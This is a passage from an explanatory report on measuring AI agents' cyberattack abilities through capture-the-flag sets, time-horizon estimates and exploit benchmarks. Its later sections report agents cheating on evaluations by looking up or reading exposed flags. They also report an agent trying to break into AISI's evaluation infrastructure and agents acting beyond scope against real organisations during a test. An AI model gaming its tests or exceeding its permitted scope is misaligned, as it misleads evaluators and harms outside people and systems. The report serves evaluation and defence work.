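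The agents might have failed at the later stages because they did not know what to do or because they lost track of what they were doing. If they lacked knowledge, supplying it should help. In *When Skills Don't Help*, Chacko, Islam and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 180 runs in which an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted 15 CTF challenges. The agent attempted each challenge three times under each of four conditions, which ranged from being given a bare description of its tools to being given 36,000 tokens of lessons, attack templates and other guidance.

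The agent succeeded in 35 of 45 runs with the bare description (78 per cent) and in 39 of 45 with all the guidance (87 per cent). The difference is not statistically significant, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from a loss of 7 percentage points to a gain of 25. The guidance may have had no effect, but the study was too small to rule out a substantial benefit. Chacko and colleagues also acknowledge that the agent solved so many challenges without guidance that it had little room to improve.

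Chacko and colleagues suggest that the agent's tools took the place of the guidance. The tools returned precise, structured results within seconds, so the agent could see when it had gone wrong. If so, this is a problem for the product rule, which treats every skill as compulsory. An evaluator who multiplied in a low score for knowledge of standard procedures would underestimate an agent whose tools made up for the gap.

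### Parts and wholes in Irregular's tests

The most direct way to check the calculation is to test the same models on separate tasks and on whole attacks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports both kinds of test for two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and the newer GPT-6 Astra. The separate tasks, which Irregular calls Atomic Challenges, have one objective each, while FrontierCyber uses real systems. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes the long scenarios, which are based on real incidents and set in simulated organisations with employees and security monitoring, where the model has to choose between routes and recover from its own errors.

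| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Separate network tasks | 94% | 100% |
| Separate vulnerability tasks | 85% | 100% |
| Separate evasion tasks | 51% | 52% |
| Long scenarios | 27% | 59% |
| Real systems | 34 of 226 (15%) | 86 of 226 (38%) |

The models are much closer on the separate tasks than on whole attacks. If every scenario needed one task of each kind, the product rule would predict success rates of 41 per cent for Sol and 52 per cent for Astra. Sol did much worse than predicted and Astra did a little better. This crude calculation ranks the two models correctly but greatly understates the gap between them.

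Compounding could account for much of the gap in scenario scores. The evasion scores are almost equal, so the gap has to come from something other than evasion. Sol's scenario score is 46 per cent of Astra's, and five steps with an 85 per cent chance each have a 44 per cent chance of all succeeding. If a typical scenario had about five steps as hard as the vulnerability tasks, a 15-point gap on those tasks would be enough to produce the gap in scenario scores. However, the number five is chosen to fit, and an evaluator who is free to choose the number of steps can match many pairs of scores.

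Ceiling effects may hide part of the gap on the separate tasks. Astra scored 100 per cent on two of the three kinds, so its results there do not show how hard a task it can manage. Sol was also near the ceiling. In an earlier report, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, both Sol and the older GPT-5.5 solved all 22 separate tasks at least once. Sol scored 98 per cent on network tasks, 91 on vulnerability tasks and 56 on evasion in that report. These scores are four to six points higher than its scores in the comparison with Astra, so differences of that size between two models may mean very little.

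A low evasion score can make a whole attack look less likely to succeed than it is. If every scenario had required an evasion step as hard as the separate evasion tasks, and allowed only one try at it, Astra could not have averaged more than 52 per cent. It averaged 59 per cent. Unless the difference is due to chance, some scenarios required less stealth, allowed another try or let the model avoid the evasion step.

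A skill that the separate tasks don't test could also explain the gap. In Irregular's *Model Evaluation*, an earlier model, GPT-5.2-Codex, scored 80 per cent on vulnerability tasks, 79 on network tasks and 49 on evasion. Multiplying these scores gives 31 per cent, but the model completed none of the scenarios. Irregular attributes this to difficulty ordering and adapting techniques over a long attempt, rather than to a missing technique. Irregular also suggests that finding the model's upper limit might require a different scaffold or better elicitation.

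Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* gives a similar explanation for GLM-5.2's results. The model solved three separate tasks and often completed the early stages of a scenario, but it never finished a whole scenario. But Irregular also found it less reliable than comparable models, so compounding alone could produce the same pattern. Evaluators could try to tell the two explanations apart by starting the model partway through a scenario. If it reliably completed the late stages from there but failed them in full runs, its problem would be carrying its progress forward.

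Multiplying an agent's scores on separate tasks seems more likely to overestimate than underestimate its chance of completing an attack, because some failures appear only when the tasks are combined. The product was too high for GPT-5.2-Codex and Sol for this reason. Irregular, in its account of the scenarios, argues instead that testing tasks separately underestimates the risk because it conceals these failures.

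The results on real systems also raise doubts about how well anyone can predict which attacks will be hard. Irregular rates the FrontierCyber challenges as Easy, Medium, Hard or Elite before any model attempts them. It considers, for example, how closely experts have already examined the code, what access the model starts with and how many flaws the model will probably have to combine. Sol solved 14 per cent of the Easy challenges, 15 per cent of the Medium and 17 per cent of the Hard. If the four groups were equal in size, the difference between Easy and Hard would be fewer than two challenges, so Sol was probably not better at the Hard ones. But if the ratings were accurate, it should have solved a smaller share of the Hard challenges than of the Easy ones.

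Astra solved 63 per cent of the Easy challenges, 30 per cent of the Medium and 39 per cent of the Hard. So the Easy label fits its results better than Sol's, though Astra also did better on Hard than on Medium. Neither model solved an Elite challenge. Nothing in Sol's results indicated that the next model's largest gain would be on the Easy targets. Irregular advises against relying on the predicted difficulty of any single challenge and judges a model's ability by the whole set. An evaluator calculating the chance of one particular attack has no such set to average over, and has to rely on this kind of prediction for each step.

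## What does a capture-the-flag score show?

A capture-the-flag (CTF) task makes some of this arithmetic unnecessary because it has the agent do a whole piece of work and scores only the result. The designer puts a string, called the flag, where only someone who uses the planted weakness should be able to read it. The agent receives a short description, any files it needs, and a command line on an isolated machine. It runs commands, reads the output, and submits a string for a program to check.

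Some of the simplest tasks are in InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 tasks from a competition for high school students. One gives the agent a copy of a computer's disk with the flag stored somewhere on it. In *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024), the agent used a standard tool to list the files on the disk and needed several tries to get the right listing. It then printed the file it had found and submitted the flag.

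Of the 85 InterCode-CTF tasks that Turtayev and colleagues used, only three are classed as exploiting a website or a running program. In the rest, the model does general computing exercises, breaks codes, reverse-engineers programs or searches files. A high score on such a set shows that a model has several skills that exploitation requires, but gives little direct evidence that it can exploit systems.

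Harder sets come closer. In its report on GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI says that its professional-level challenges require at least two linked exploitation steps, and that a model cannot solve them by copying textbook examples. OpenAI runs the model 16 times on each challenge and reports a measure named pass@12, the chance that at least one of 12 attempts succeeds. If *c* of the 16 runs succeed, the usual formula is

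pass@12 = 1 − C(16 − *c*, 12) / C(16, 12)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. One success in 16 runs gives 75 per cent, and two give 95 per cent. A model that solved every challenge exactly once in 16 tries would therefore score 75 per cent on the whole set, though any single try would fail about 94 per cent of the time. This measure is useful for finding out what a model can do at its best, but it greatly overstates how reliably the model does it.

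### What the exercise keeps and what it removes

A CTF task keeps the trial and error of a real attack, because the agent isn't told which commands to run and has to interpret unfamiliar output and give up on ideas that fail. It also gives a clear sign of success. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) point out in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* that real attackers usually get one too, because they gain access or can read something secret.

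An agent in a CTF knows that a solution exists. A real attacker may spend weeks on a system that has no usable flaw, and has to decide which leads to pursue and when to stop. GPT-5.6 Sol solved nearly all of OpenAI's CTF challenges, but this kind of judgement was its main weakness when OpenAI tested it on widely used, well-defended software. Sol found plausible flaws and partly exploited some of them, but it was poor at choosing which deserved more effort, and it never produced a complete working exploit.

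The task description also states the goal, whereas an intruder in a company's network has to work out what is worth taking. A CTF task therefore can't show whether the coding agent would notice an opportunity unprompted, and neither can a direct question about the deployment credential.

Most CTF tasks have no defenders, so the agent can guess wrongly hundreds of times or crash the target without penalty. Wei and colleagues distinguish targets that an attacker can reset from targets that retain the effects of earlier attempts. An attacker can reset a copy of a program on their own machine as often as they like, whereas a login page may lock the account after a few wrong passwords. An agent with a 2 per cent chance per attempt has about a 98 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 200 independent attempts, but only a 2 per cent chance against a target that allows one attempt. A pass@12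 score is relevant to targets that can be reset, but could be very misleading for targets that allow only one attempt.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) acknowledges that CTF tasks test only pre-scripted attack paths and isolated technical skills. For a "High" rating of cyber capability, it requires excellent results on CTFs and two other tests, but does not treat even all three together as sufficient. This rule is reasonable for outside attacks on well-defended systems, but not for the coding agent, which needs no exploit to release unapproved code.

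### Rating tasks by the time they take an expert

The percentage of tasks a model solves depends on how hard the tasks are, so a score of 60 per cent on one set can't be compared directly with a score on another. AISI tries to solve this by rating tasks on how long they take a human expert. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes this method and applies it to a suite of narrow cyber tasks, which are self-contained exercises in skills such as attacking websites or reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its original code). AISI timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and relies on experts' estimates for the rest.

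AISI then runs a model on the suite with a simple scaffold and at most 2.5 million tokens per task. From the results it estimates the model's time horizon, the length of task at which the model would succeed 80 per cent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes, so it should solve four out of five tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, provided they resemble the ones in the suite. The model itself may take more or less time.

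In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate for the period since late 2024 was 4.7 months. The horizon grows almost threefold in a year at the slower rate and almost sixfold at the faster one. Leaving out any one model changes the February estimate to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the trend does not depend on a single unusual model. The research non-profit METR's results on software engineering, a related but broader skill, imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months.

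AISI then tested Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which far exceeded both trends, but it could not measure by how much because the suite had too few hard tasks. Evaluators can locate an 80 per cent horizon only if some tasks are long enough that the model often fails them. The longest task in the suite takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take 8 hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did so on five, and on the sixth once AISI removed the token cap.

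Six tasks are also a small sample. If they were chosen at random from all tasks of that length, a model that solved all six could still have a true success rate as low as 61 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, which is below the threshold. The same score would also be consistent with a model that can complete tasks that take an expert several weeks.

The token cap makes models from different years comparable, but it also limits their performance. AISI says that without the cap, success rates are too high for it to calculate a horizon. In its tests on simulated networks, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens, and performance would probably still improve with more. The published horizon is therefore a good measure of how fast models are improving under fixed conditions, but it is a poor estimate of their latent ability, which it almost certainly understates.

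### How the score depends on effort

InterCode-CTF shows how much a score can change when evaluators try harder. In March 2024, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 1.0 solved 24 of 81 tasks, or 29 per cent. Later that year EnIGMA, an agent with specially built interactive tools, solved 72 of 100. In December, Turtayev and colleagues got an agent to solve 81 of 85, or 95 per cent, with ordinary prompting, standard tools and several attempts per task.

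Comparing these three figures exaggerates the effect of better agent design, because both the models and the tasks differed. Turtayev and colleagues left out 15 tasks they considered unsolvable, mostly because those tasks needed internet resources that were unavailable. If EnIGMA failed all 15, its 72 successes would be 85 per cent of the remaining tasks.

The comparisons within the study by Turtayev and colleagues are more informative. With InterCode's original agent design, GPT-4o solved 26 of the 85 tasks in one attempt and 43 with ten attempts. The researchers then gave the agent a fuller record of its own actions, installed tools it had tried to use, and prompted it to write a thought before each command. With these changes, GPT-4o solved 83 per cent. The final version had more turns, up to five attempts, and a plan from a stronger model, o1-preview.

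They also changed the final version one part at a time to see which parts mattered. The agent solved ten fewer tasks when the much smaller GPT-4o-mini replaced GPT-4o, and eight fewer when they went back to InterCode's original way of reading the model's commands. This formatting detail thus made almost as much difference as the choice between a large and a small model, and an evaluator could easily have mistaken the formatting failures for a lack of hacking skill.

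Wei and colleagues studied what an attacker could achieve with a small budget and no outside help. Their agent used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, a model that anyone can download and modify. They tried five ways to improve it:

- letting it attempt each task several times
- allowing more turns per attempt
- having it rewrite its own instructions after each failure
- training it on 33 of its own successful runs
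- having it redesign the workflow of its scaffold

On 36 InterCode-CTF tasks, the original agent succeeded in 58 per cent of single attempts. The best method, rewriting the agent's instructions, improved this by more than 40 per cent, which implies a success rate of at least 81 per cent. It used eight hours of computing on one high-end chip, costing less than $36. Part of the improvement comes from allowing the agent several attempts, while the baseline allows only one. An attacker who could reset the target would also make repeated attempts. Without resets, the attacker would have to improve the agent beforehand by training it or redesigning its workflow, which needs more computing.

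The coding agent can write and test code on its own copy of the repository any number of times, but it cannot undo a release once customers' machines have installed it. A company using a capture-the-flag score to estimate its agent's ability would therefore need to know the success rate for a single attempt as well as the rate over many attempts.

Wei and colleagues recommend that evaluators keep adding attempts and turns until the score stops rising, and that they show it has stopped. This is a sensible minimum, but a better scaffold can still raise the score after that.

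### When the tasks become too easy

A capture-the-flag (CTF) set is saturated once nearly every good model solves nearly every task, and its scores then no longer distinguish between models. This happened to OpenAI's internal CTF set within about a year. OpenAI rebuilt the set in July 2025, adding recent challenges and removing trivial ones. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27 per cent in August and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 76 per cent in November.

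By the time of GPT-5.6 Sol, in 2026, most of OpenAI's original challenges were saturated, so OpenAI switched to 63 that GPT-5.3-Codex had rarely solved, even with a lot of computing power. Sol scored 96.7 per cent on them. Because this set was harder, the score is not directly comparable with the earlier 27 and 76 per cent, and a graph joining the three would understate the progress. Choosing tasks that one model failed slightly overstates progress, since some of those failures will have been bad luck, but luck cannot account for a score this high.

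OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that OpenAI has retired the CTF set, along with a test on flaws in web applications. OpenAI now relies mainly on tests that use flaws in real software and on expert assessments. It rated Astra "Critical" for cyber capability, its highest level and one level above Sol. Sol had already scored 96.7 per cent on the CTF set, so the set could have shown almost none of that difference.

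The flag format can still be useful if the flaws are hard enough. OpenAI built 22 challenges around real software components, nearly all with previously unknown flaws. Astra recovered the flag in 10 of them and Sol in one. If an agent solves nearly every challenge in a set, its score gives only a lower bound on its ability.

Scores on public challenge sets have risen in the same way. Irregular reports that the best scores on Cybench, a set of 40 challenges from four competitions, rose from 10 per cent in early 2024 to 82 per cent in November 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 later solved nearly all the Cybench challenges that Anthropic ran, and Anthropic then called the set saturated. But solutions to public challenges are often available online, so a model can recover a flag without the skill the challenge was meant to test.

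### Flags without the intended skill

An agent might remember a flag from its training data, look up a solution on the web, or find the flag in a file the designers forgot to protect. A grader that compares strings gives full marks in each case. Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, examined the complete logs of 1,435 attempts by six recent models at 240 challenges. For each success, they located where the flag first appeared and checked whether the agent had carried out an attack on the target before then.

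The agents recovered 1,056 flags. The logs showed an executed attack behind 72.9 per cent of them. For another 10.9 per cent, the agent had worked out the answer in its reasoning without running anything, and human reviewers confirmed that the derivation was sound. The remaining 16.2 per cent had neither kind of support. On Cybench, the unsupported share was 31 per cent.

In one unsupported success, the agent could not download the program it was supposed to examine. It remarked that the challenge was well known and produced the flag from memory. In another, the agent could not reach the target, so it found a written solution containing the flag in the competition organisers' public repository. Only 17 of the unsupported successes relied on memory or outside sources, while 151 relied on exposed flags. Contamination, the usual explanation for suspiciously high scores, was a much smaller problem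 here than careless task design.

When Milner and colleagues counted only executed attacks, each model's score fell by 17 to 23 per cent, and the ranking of the models changed considerably. This count is probably too strict, because working out an answer by reasoning is a real skill. The logs are also hard to judge on very easy challenges, where the designers may have intended solvers to read an exposed flag. When security researchers rechecked a sample of 92 attempts, they agreed with 93.5 per cent of the verdicts that an attack had occurred and 86.7 per cent of the verdicts that none had.

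Shortcuts are more common when agents have access to the web. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) gave 22 models web search and 23 Cybench challenges of medium difficulty. The models recovered the flag in 41.5 per cent of runs on average, but in only 26.1 per cent without any sign of a shortcut. Nobody had told the models in these runs not to look up the answer, so "cheating" is a strong word for it. Adding an instruction to solve the challenge legitimately reduced the share of successes that involved a shortcut from 37 to 15 per cent. A sterner instruction, with a list of forbidden actions and a threat of automatic failure, reduced it to 6 per cent.

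Agents in AISI's cyber tests sometimes break the rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) defines cheating as reaching a goal by an action that is outside the task's scope or that the rules forbid. An automated monitor checked the tests' logs and detected attempts to cheat by every model examined, though it may have missed some cases. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that there were five models and that GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1 per cent of runs. More capable models did not cheat consistently more or less than weaker ones, which suggests to AISI that training methods matter as well as ability.

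These cheating attempts do not necessarily inflate AISI's published scores. Its staff read the logs by hand before publishing and, to the best of their knowledge, have caught all successful cheating. Asking the models cannot replace this review, because they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time.

### What a shortcut says about ability

To test whether a model can find and use a particular flaw, an evaluator has to discard any flag that the model obtained another way. But a discarded run is not evidence that the model lacks the skill, because a model that looks up the answer may never have tried to solve the challenge. Results from Kouremetis and colleagues show how large an effect shortcuts can have on a score. The table gives the number of flags, out of 23, that each of four models recovered, with the number obtained without a shortcut in brackets.

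| Model | No instruction about shortcuts | Told to solve it legitimately |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19 (8) | 20 (20) |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 (2) | 11 (9) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20 (15) | 17 (12) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9 (7) | 6 (3) |

Claude Opus 4.8 solved 19 challenges without the instruction, but only 8 of them legitimately. With the instruction, it solved 20 legitimately. Counting every shortcut as a failure would therefore have put its ability at 8 challenges when it could solve at least 20, and the raw score of 19 was a much closer estimate. GPT-5.4's legitimate solutions also rose, from 2 to 9. Those of Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash fell by three and four, but two runs of the same model can differ by about four tasks by chance. Across all the models, the average rate of legitimate solutions rose from 26 to 36 per cent. The best response to a shortcut is therefore to close it and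 run the task again.

Some shortcuts are themselves evidence of exploitation ability. Looking up a published solution is weak evidence, because nobody has published one for a particular company's network. Finding a flag that the designers left exposed is stronger evidence, because real companies also leave secrets exposed. The PocketOS agent found its access token in a similar way.

The most relevant shortcuts are attacks on the test itself. In one of AISI's tests, a configuration error had made the task impossible. The agent wrote code and ran it on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure. The attempt set off a security alert and caused no damage, though AISI believes it could have succeeded against a less secure system. A grader would record this run as a failure because the agent never found the flag. Yet the agent had identified a target nobody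 had given it and planned a way to reach it, and an ordinary CTF task tests neither ability.

A more serious case followed later in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* describes agents that took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber test. OpenAI says the test was a CTF exercise that required agents to break into three connected simulated environments and retrieve a final flag. The instructions listed which networks were in scope and named several systems that were not. AISI identified 19 events in which agents went beyond the scope, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest another developer's models. What the agents managed to do to those outside systems is direct evidence of their ability, whatever they scored on the exercise.

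Such runs also provide evidence of what an agent is inclined to do, which a CTF score is not meant to measure. Evaluators can keep both kinds of evidence if they record legitimate solutions, shortcuts and failures separately, and note what access each shortcut gained. Suppose the software company gave its coding agent a CTF task with a planted flaw, and the agent ignored the flaw and used an unprotected release key to get the flag. The agent would have failed under the rules of the exercise, but this would be the most important result of the test for a company worried about its deployment credential.

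## What do results on real software vulnerabilities add?

Unlike capture-the-flag tasks, tests on real software may have no solution. Many flaws can only crash a program, and often nobody knows which ones. But these tests use large programs and the defences that attackers actually face, and agents sometimes find previously unknown flaws.

### From a flaw to an attack

An attacker with an unfamiliar program first has to find a flaw. The attacker then reproduces it by constructing an input that triggers it, which usually crashes the program. Next, the attacker exploits the flaw by shaping that input until the program does something useful for the attacker, such as running the attacker's code. Finally, the exploit has to work against a defended target, which may run a slightly different version of the program and have protections designed to make exploits fail.

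An agent that succeeds at one stage may fail at the next, because the stages need different skills. It may find a flaw just by reading source code, but an exploit depends on what the program holds in memory as it runs, which the source code doesn't show. A crash can even happen by luck. Fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of random inputs, have triggered thousands of flaws this way, including some that no one can exploit.

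*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can reproduce 1,507 historical flaws from 188 software projects. The agent receives the code from before the fix and a short description of the flaw, and must produce an input that crashes the old version but not the fixed one. The best score in the paper was 22 per cent, by GPT-5 on a sample of 300 flaws. By June 2026, GPT-5.5 had scored 81.8 per cent, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*. Epoch AI, in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), considers the test essentially saturated, partly because about 5 per cent of the descriptions are too vague to identify the flaw.

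The score also depends on how much the evaluators tell the agent about each flaw. GPT-4.1 reproduced 3.5 per cent of the flaws when it received only the code, and 9.4 per cent when it also received a description of the flaw. It reached 13.1 per cent when it could also see where the program had crashed, and 17.1 per cent when it had the fix as well.

### Turning a crash into control

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent an input that already triggers a flaw and asks it to develop a working exploit. Of the 898 flaws, 520 are in ordinary programs such as media software, 185 are in V8 (the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome and related browsers) and 193 are in the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. The agent also gets a description of the flaw, the source code, the compiled program and a running copy on another machine, which it can attack repeatedly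 and reset. By default it doesn't get the fix, which would show where the mistake is.

An attempt counts as a success if the agent retrieves a flag that it can read only by running code with privileges it shouldn't have, and a second AI agent judges from the record of the attempt that it used the intended flaw. On 58 attempts that researchers had labelled by hand, a judge using GPT-5.5 agreed with every label, and one using Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with 56. In both of its errors, the Opus 4.6 judge accepted an exploit of the wrong flaw. Claude was the only judge of Claude Mythos Preview's attempts, so Mythos Preview's total may be slightly too high.

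In the main results, from May 2026, each agent had one two-hour attempt at each flaw, with standard defences switched off and the developers' safety filters disabled where possible. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 flaws (17 per cent), GPT-5.5 on 120 (13 per cent) and GPT-5.4 on 54. The other four models succeeded on at most 15 each.

These percentages understate how well the agents did, because some of the flaws could not be exploited. The benchmark's designers told Epoch AI that 60 to 70 per cent of the flaws probably allow an attacker to run code when the defences are off. If so, Mythos Preview exploited between 25 and 30 per cent of the exploitable flaws.

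Some failures also had little to do with skill. GPT-5.4 declined 36 of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 solved only 7, while the older Opus 4.6 solved 15. In the logs, Opus 4.7 often decided a flaw was unexploitable and stopped early. It spent an average of 14 minutes per task, compared with 67 for Opus 4.6.

Many successful break-ins didn't count toward the official score because the agent had used a flaw other than the one assigned. Mythos Preview retrieved 226 flags in total and GPT-5.5 retrieved 210, which is a much smaller gap than the one between their official scores. Usually the agent had noticed a more useful flaw near the one it was studying. In a few cases it gave up on the assigned flaw and searched the program for new ones. The official score is the right one for judging how serious a particular flaw is, but the number of break-ins is more relevant for estimating what an agent could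 do to a system.

Wang, Schiller and colleagues then reran the solved tasks with standard defences turned on. One defence loads a program at unpredictable places in memory, so an exploit can't rely on fixed addresses. Another, V8's sandbox, confines the damage from a memory error to one region.

| Software | Mythos Preview, defences off | Defences on | GPT-5.5, defences off | Defences on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
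| Ordinary programs | 107 | 25 | 71 | 10 |
| V8 | 38 | 17 | 27 | 3 |
| Linux kernel | 12 | 3 | 22 | 8 |
| Total | 157 | 45 | 120 | 21 |

With the defences on, Mythos Preview repeated 29 per cent of its successes and GPT-5.5 repeated 18 per cent. The other five models together repeated 3 out of 92. A score without defences can be a poor guide to how a model would do against a protected system. GPT-5.4 had about a third as many successes as Mythos Preview with the defences off, but only a fifteenth as many with them on. The figures with defences on are lower bounds, because the agents did not retry tasks they had failed without defences, and they may have failed some of those by bad luck.

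With six hours per task, Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first 30 minutes, but Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks well after two hours. Later scores suggest that the May results were too low. In June, Neowin reported 25.95 per cent for GPT-5.5, almost twice its May score. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version specialised for security work, scored 39.5 per cent.

In July, agents in an ExploitGym run broke into another company's systems. OpenAI later used a revised version of ExploitGym with 869 flaws, no internet connection, and a limit on tokens rather than time. GPT-6 Astra scored 42.4 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 30.3 per cent, according to launch figures repeated by the security vendor Penligent. If 60 to 70 per cent of the flaws are exploitable, Astra's score is already well over half the highest possible score.

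### Sixteen steps inside one skill

Unlike ExploitGym, *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) gives credit for partial progress. It divides exploit development into 16 capabilities in five tiers, and a program checks each capability. It uses 41 known V8 flaws, with V8's sandbox switched on. The agent gets the source code and the fix, but no input that triggers the flaw. Each model had three attempts at each flaw, with up to 300 turns per attempt, and the table counts the flaws on which at least one attempt reached the tier.

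| Tier, from lowest to highest | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the faulty code | 41 | 41 | 40 | 40 |
| Trigger the flaw | 37 | 27 | 23 | 5 |
| Gain some control inside the sandbox | 35 | 13 | 16 | 0 |
| Gain control of memory outside it | 21 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Take over the program | 18 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The two capabilities in the top tier are redirecting the program and running the agent's own code. Mythos Preview achieved both on all 18 flaws. GPT-5.5 redirected the program on its one flaw, but ran its own code there only when it used OpenAI's coding tool as the scaffold.

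If Lee and Brumley had measured only whether models could cause crashes, GPT-5.5 would have looked about three-quarters as capable as Mythos Preview. The tiers show that escaping the sandbox is the main obstacle. Mythos Preview escaped on 21 of the 35 flaws where it had gained control inside it. The eight other models together escaped in 2 of 54 such cases.

The tiers work like milestones that an agent passes in order. If every flaw that reaches a tier has also passed the ones below it, Mythos Preview's chances of moving up multiply exactly to its final result:

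37/41 × 35/37 × 21/35 × 18/21 = 18/41

Gemini 3.1 Pro never got past the sandbox, so its chances at the later steps remain unknown.

Lee and Brumley attribute the barrier to the models' reasoning rather than their budget, because the attempts that stalled there had not generally used up their turns. But a model can also stop because it gives up too soon. When the researchers added prompts to keep going and to submit partial work, GPT-5.5 gained control inside the sandbox on 22 flaws instead of 13, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 to 8. The prompts lowered Mythos Preview's top-tier total from 18 to 16, but it succeeded on some different flaws. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that it ran its own code on 21 flaws across both sets of attempts.

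The choice of flaws also greatly affects the score. With defences on, Mythos Preview exploited 18 of ExploitBench's 41 V8 flaws (44 per cent) but 17 of ExploitGym's 185 (9 per cent). ExploitBench uses flaws that experts know or strongly suspect to be exploitable, gives the agent the fix and counts the best of three attempts. Many of ExploitGym's V8 flaws come from fuzzers, and some probably can't be exploited. Neither percentage would be a sensible estimate of the agent's chance of exploiting an arbitrary flaw in another program.

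A score of zero at the top of the ladder doesn't rule out a successful attack either. In July 2026, the British and American government testing institutes (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026) found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 could not use any of the 41 flaws to run its own code, while the strongest models did so with 20 on average. Yet Kimi K3 completed AISI's 32-step simulated intrusion in one of ten attempts, so breaking into a weakly defended network evidently doesn't require expertise in browser exploits.

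### Flaws the model may remember

Contamination is a risk in these benchmarks because the flaws are public and many have published explanations or exploits. Lee and Brumley change the memory layout between checks, so an exploit copied with fixed addresses fails. This stops a model from passing by reproducing such an exploit from its training data, but the model can still reuse the exploit's method.

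GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, even at the lowest reasoning setting tested. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5 per cent, according to The Next Web (2026). OpenAI gave each model five attempts per flaw and awarded full marks if any attempt ran the agent's own code. OpenAI warns that contamination may have inflated the results. In one task, Astra received the description of and fix for the flaw CVE-2023-6702 but failed to exploit it. It then recalled a different flaw from 2024, also present in that version of V8, and used it to run its code.

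This is still evidence of ability, since real attackers often use known flaws against old software, but it is not evidence that Astra could exploit the flaw it was given. ExploitBench has no judge to check which flaw an exploit used, so a perfect score can hide a failure to exploit the assigned flaw. Mythos Preview, an older model with a much lower score, did exploit CVE-2023-6702. According to Cheng and colleagues, it used a method that Lee and another expert had privately considered and dismissed as too complex.

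To reduce contamination, OpenAI built a new version of ExploitBench from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff (when its training data ends). Astra scored 39.0 per cent and Sol 11.5 per cent, according to the launch figures that Penligent repeats. Sol looked fairly close to Astra on the old version, but on the new one Astra scored more than three times as high as Sol.

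Contamination may not explain the whole drop from 100 to 39 per cent, because the newer flaws may be harder and the scoring may differ. The new figures are rates of code execution. If 39 per cent is the chance of success per attempt, and is the same for every flaw, five attempts would produce at least one success on about 92 per cent of the flaws.

Evidence from other benchmarks is mixed. Wang, Shi and colleagues compared four models' success on CyberGym flaws from before and after each model's knowledge cutoff and found no statistically significant difference, but the later groups were small. GPT-4.1 reproduced 9.7 per cent of the earlier flaws and 5.6 per cent of the later ones (8 out of 142), a gap that could be due to chance or a large effect. Cheng and colleagues used 12 smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain, whose exploits became public only after the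 models' cutoffs, so the models can't have remembered the solutions. Mythos Preview had to find the flaws as well as exploit them, and it succeeded on all 12 within eight attempts each.

### Flaws nobody knew about

An agent that finds and exploits a new flaw in current software provides the strongest evidence of this kind. Its training data may have included similar flaws and general methods, as a human expert's training would, but no one had written a solution to this one. The result is also easy to check by running the exploit on the real program. In OpenAI's test on recent V8 flaws, Astra's task was to use the flaws it was given, but it found two previously unknown ones and used them in its exploits.

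OpenAI's experts also tested whether Astra could attack hardened software without human guidance. They gave it a goal, source code, working copies of the targets, common research tools and web access. It could delegate parts of the task to up to 64 subagents. The experts supervised the work for safety and checked the results, but were not allowed to suggest ideas or steer the research.

In the browser test, Astra found several unknown flaws and after 29 hours had an exploit that ran code outside the browser's sandbox. The experts then discovered that the test copy of the browser lacked some of the official release's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the exploit to that release. It succeeded after another 12 hours. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), opening a prepared file in the browser was enough to let the attacker run commands on the computer. In the operating-system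 test, Astra took less than 12 hours to find several unknown flaws and use one to go from an ordinary user account to full administrator control.

These tests set a high lower bound on Astra's ability, since it could go from source code to a working exploit in less than two days for at least one widely used browser and one operating system. They don't show how often it would succeed on other targets. In Irregular's FrontierCyber tests of the same model, no attack on a fully hardened target succeeded, so the outcome may depend heavily on the target or the effort allowed.

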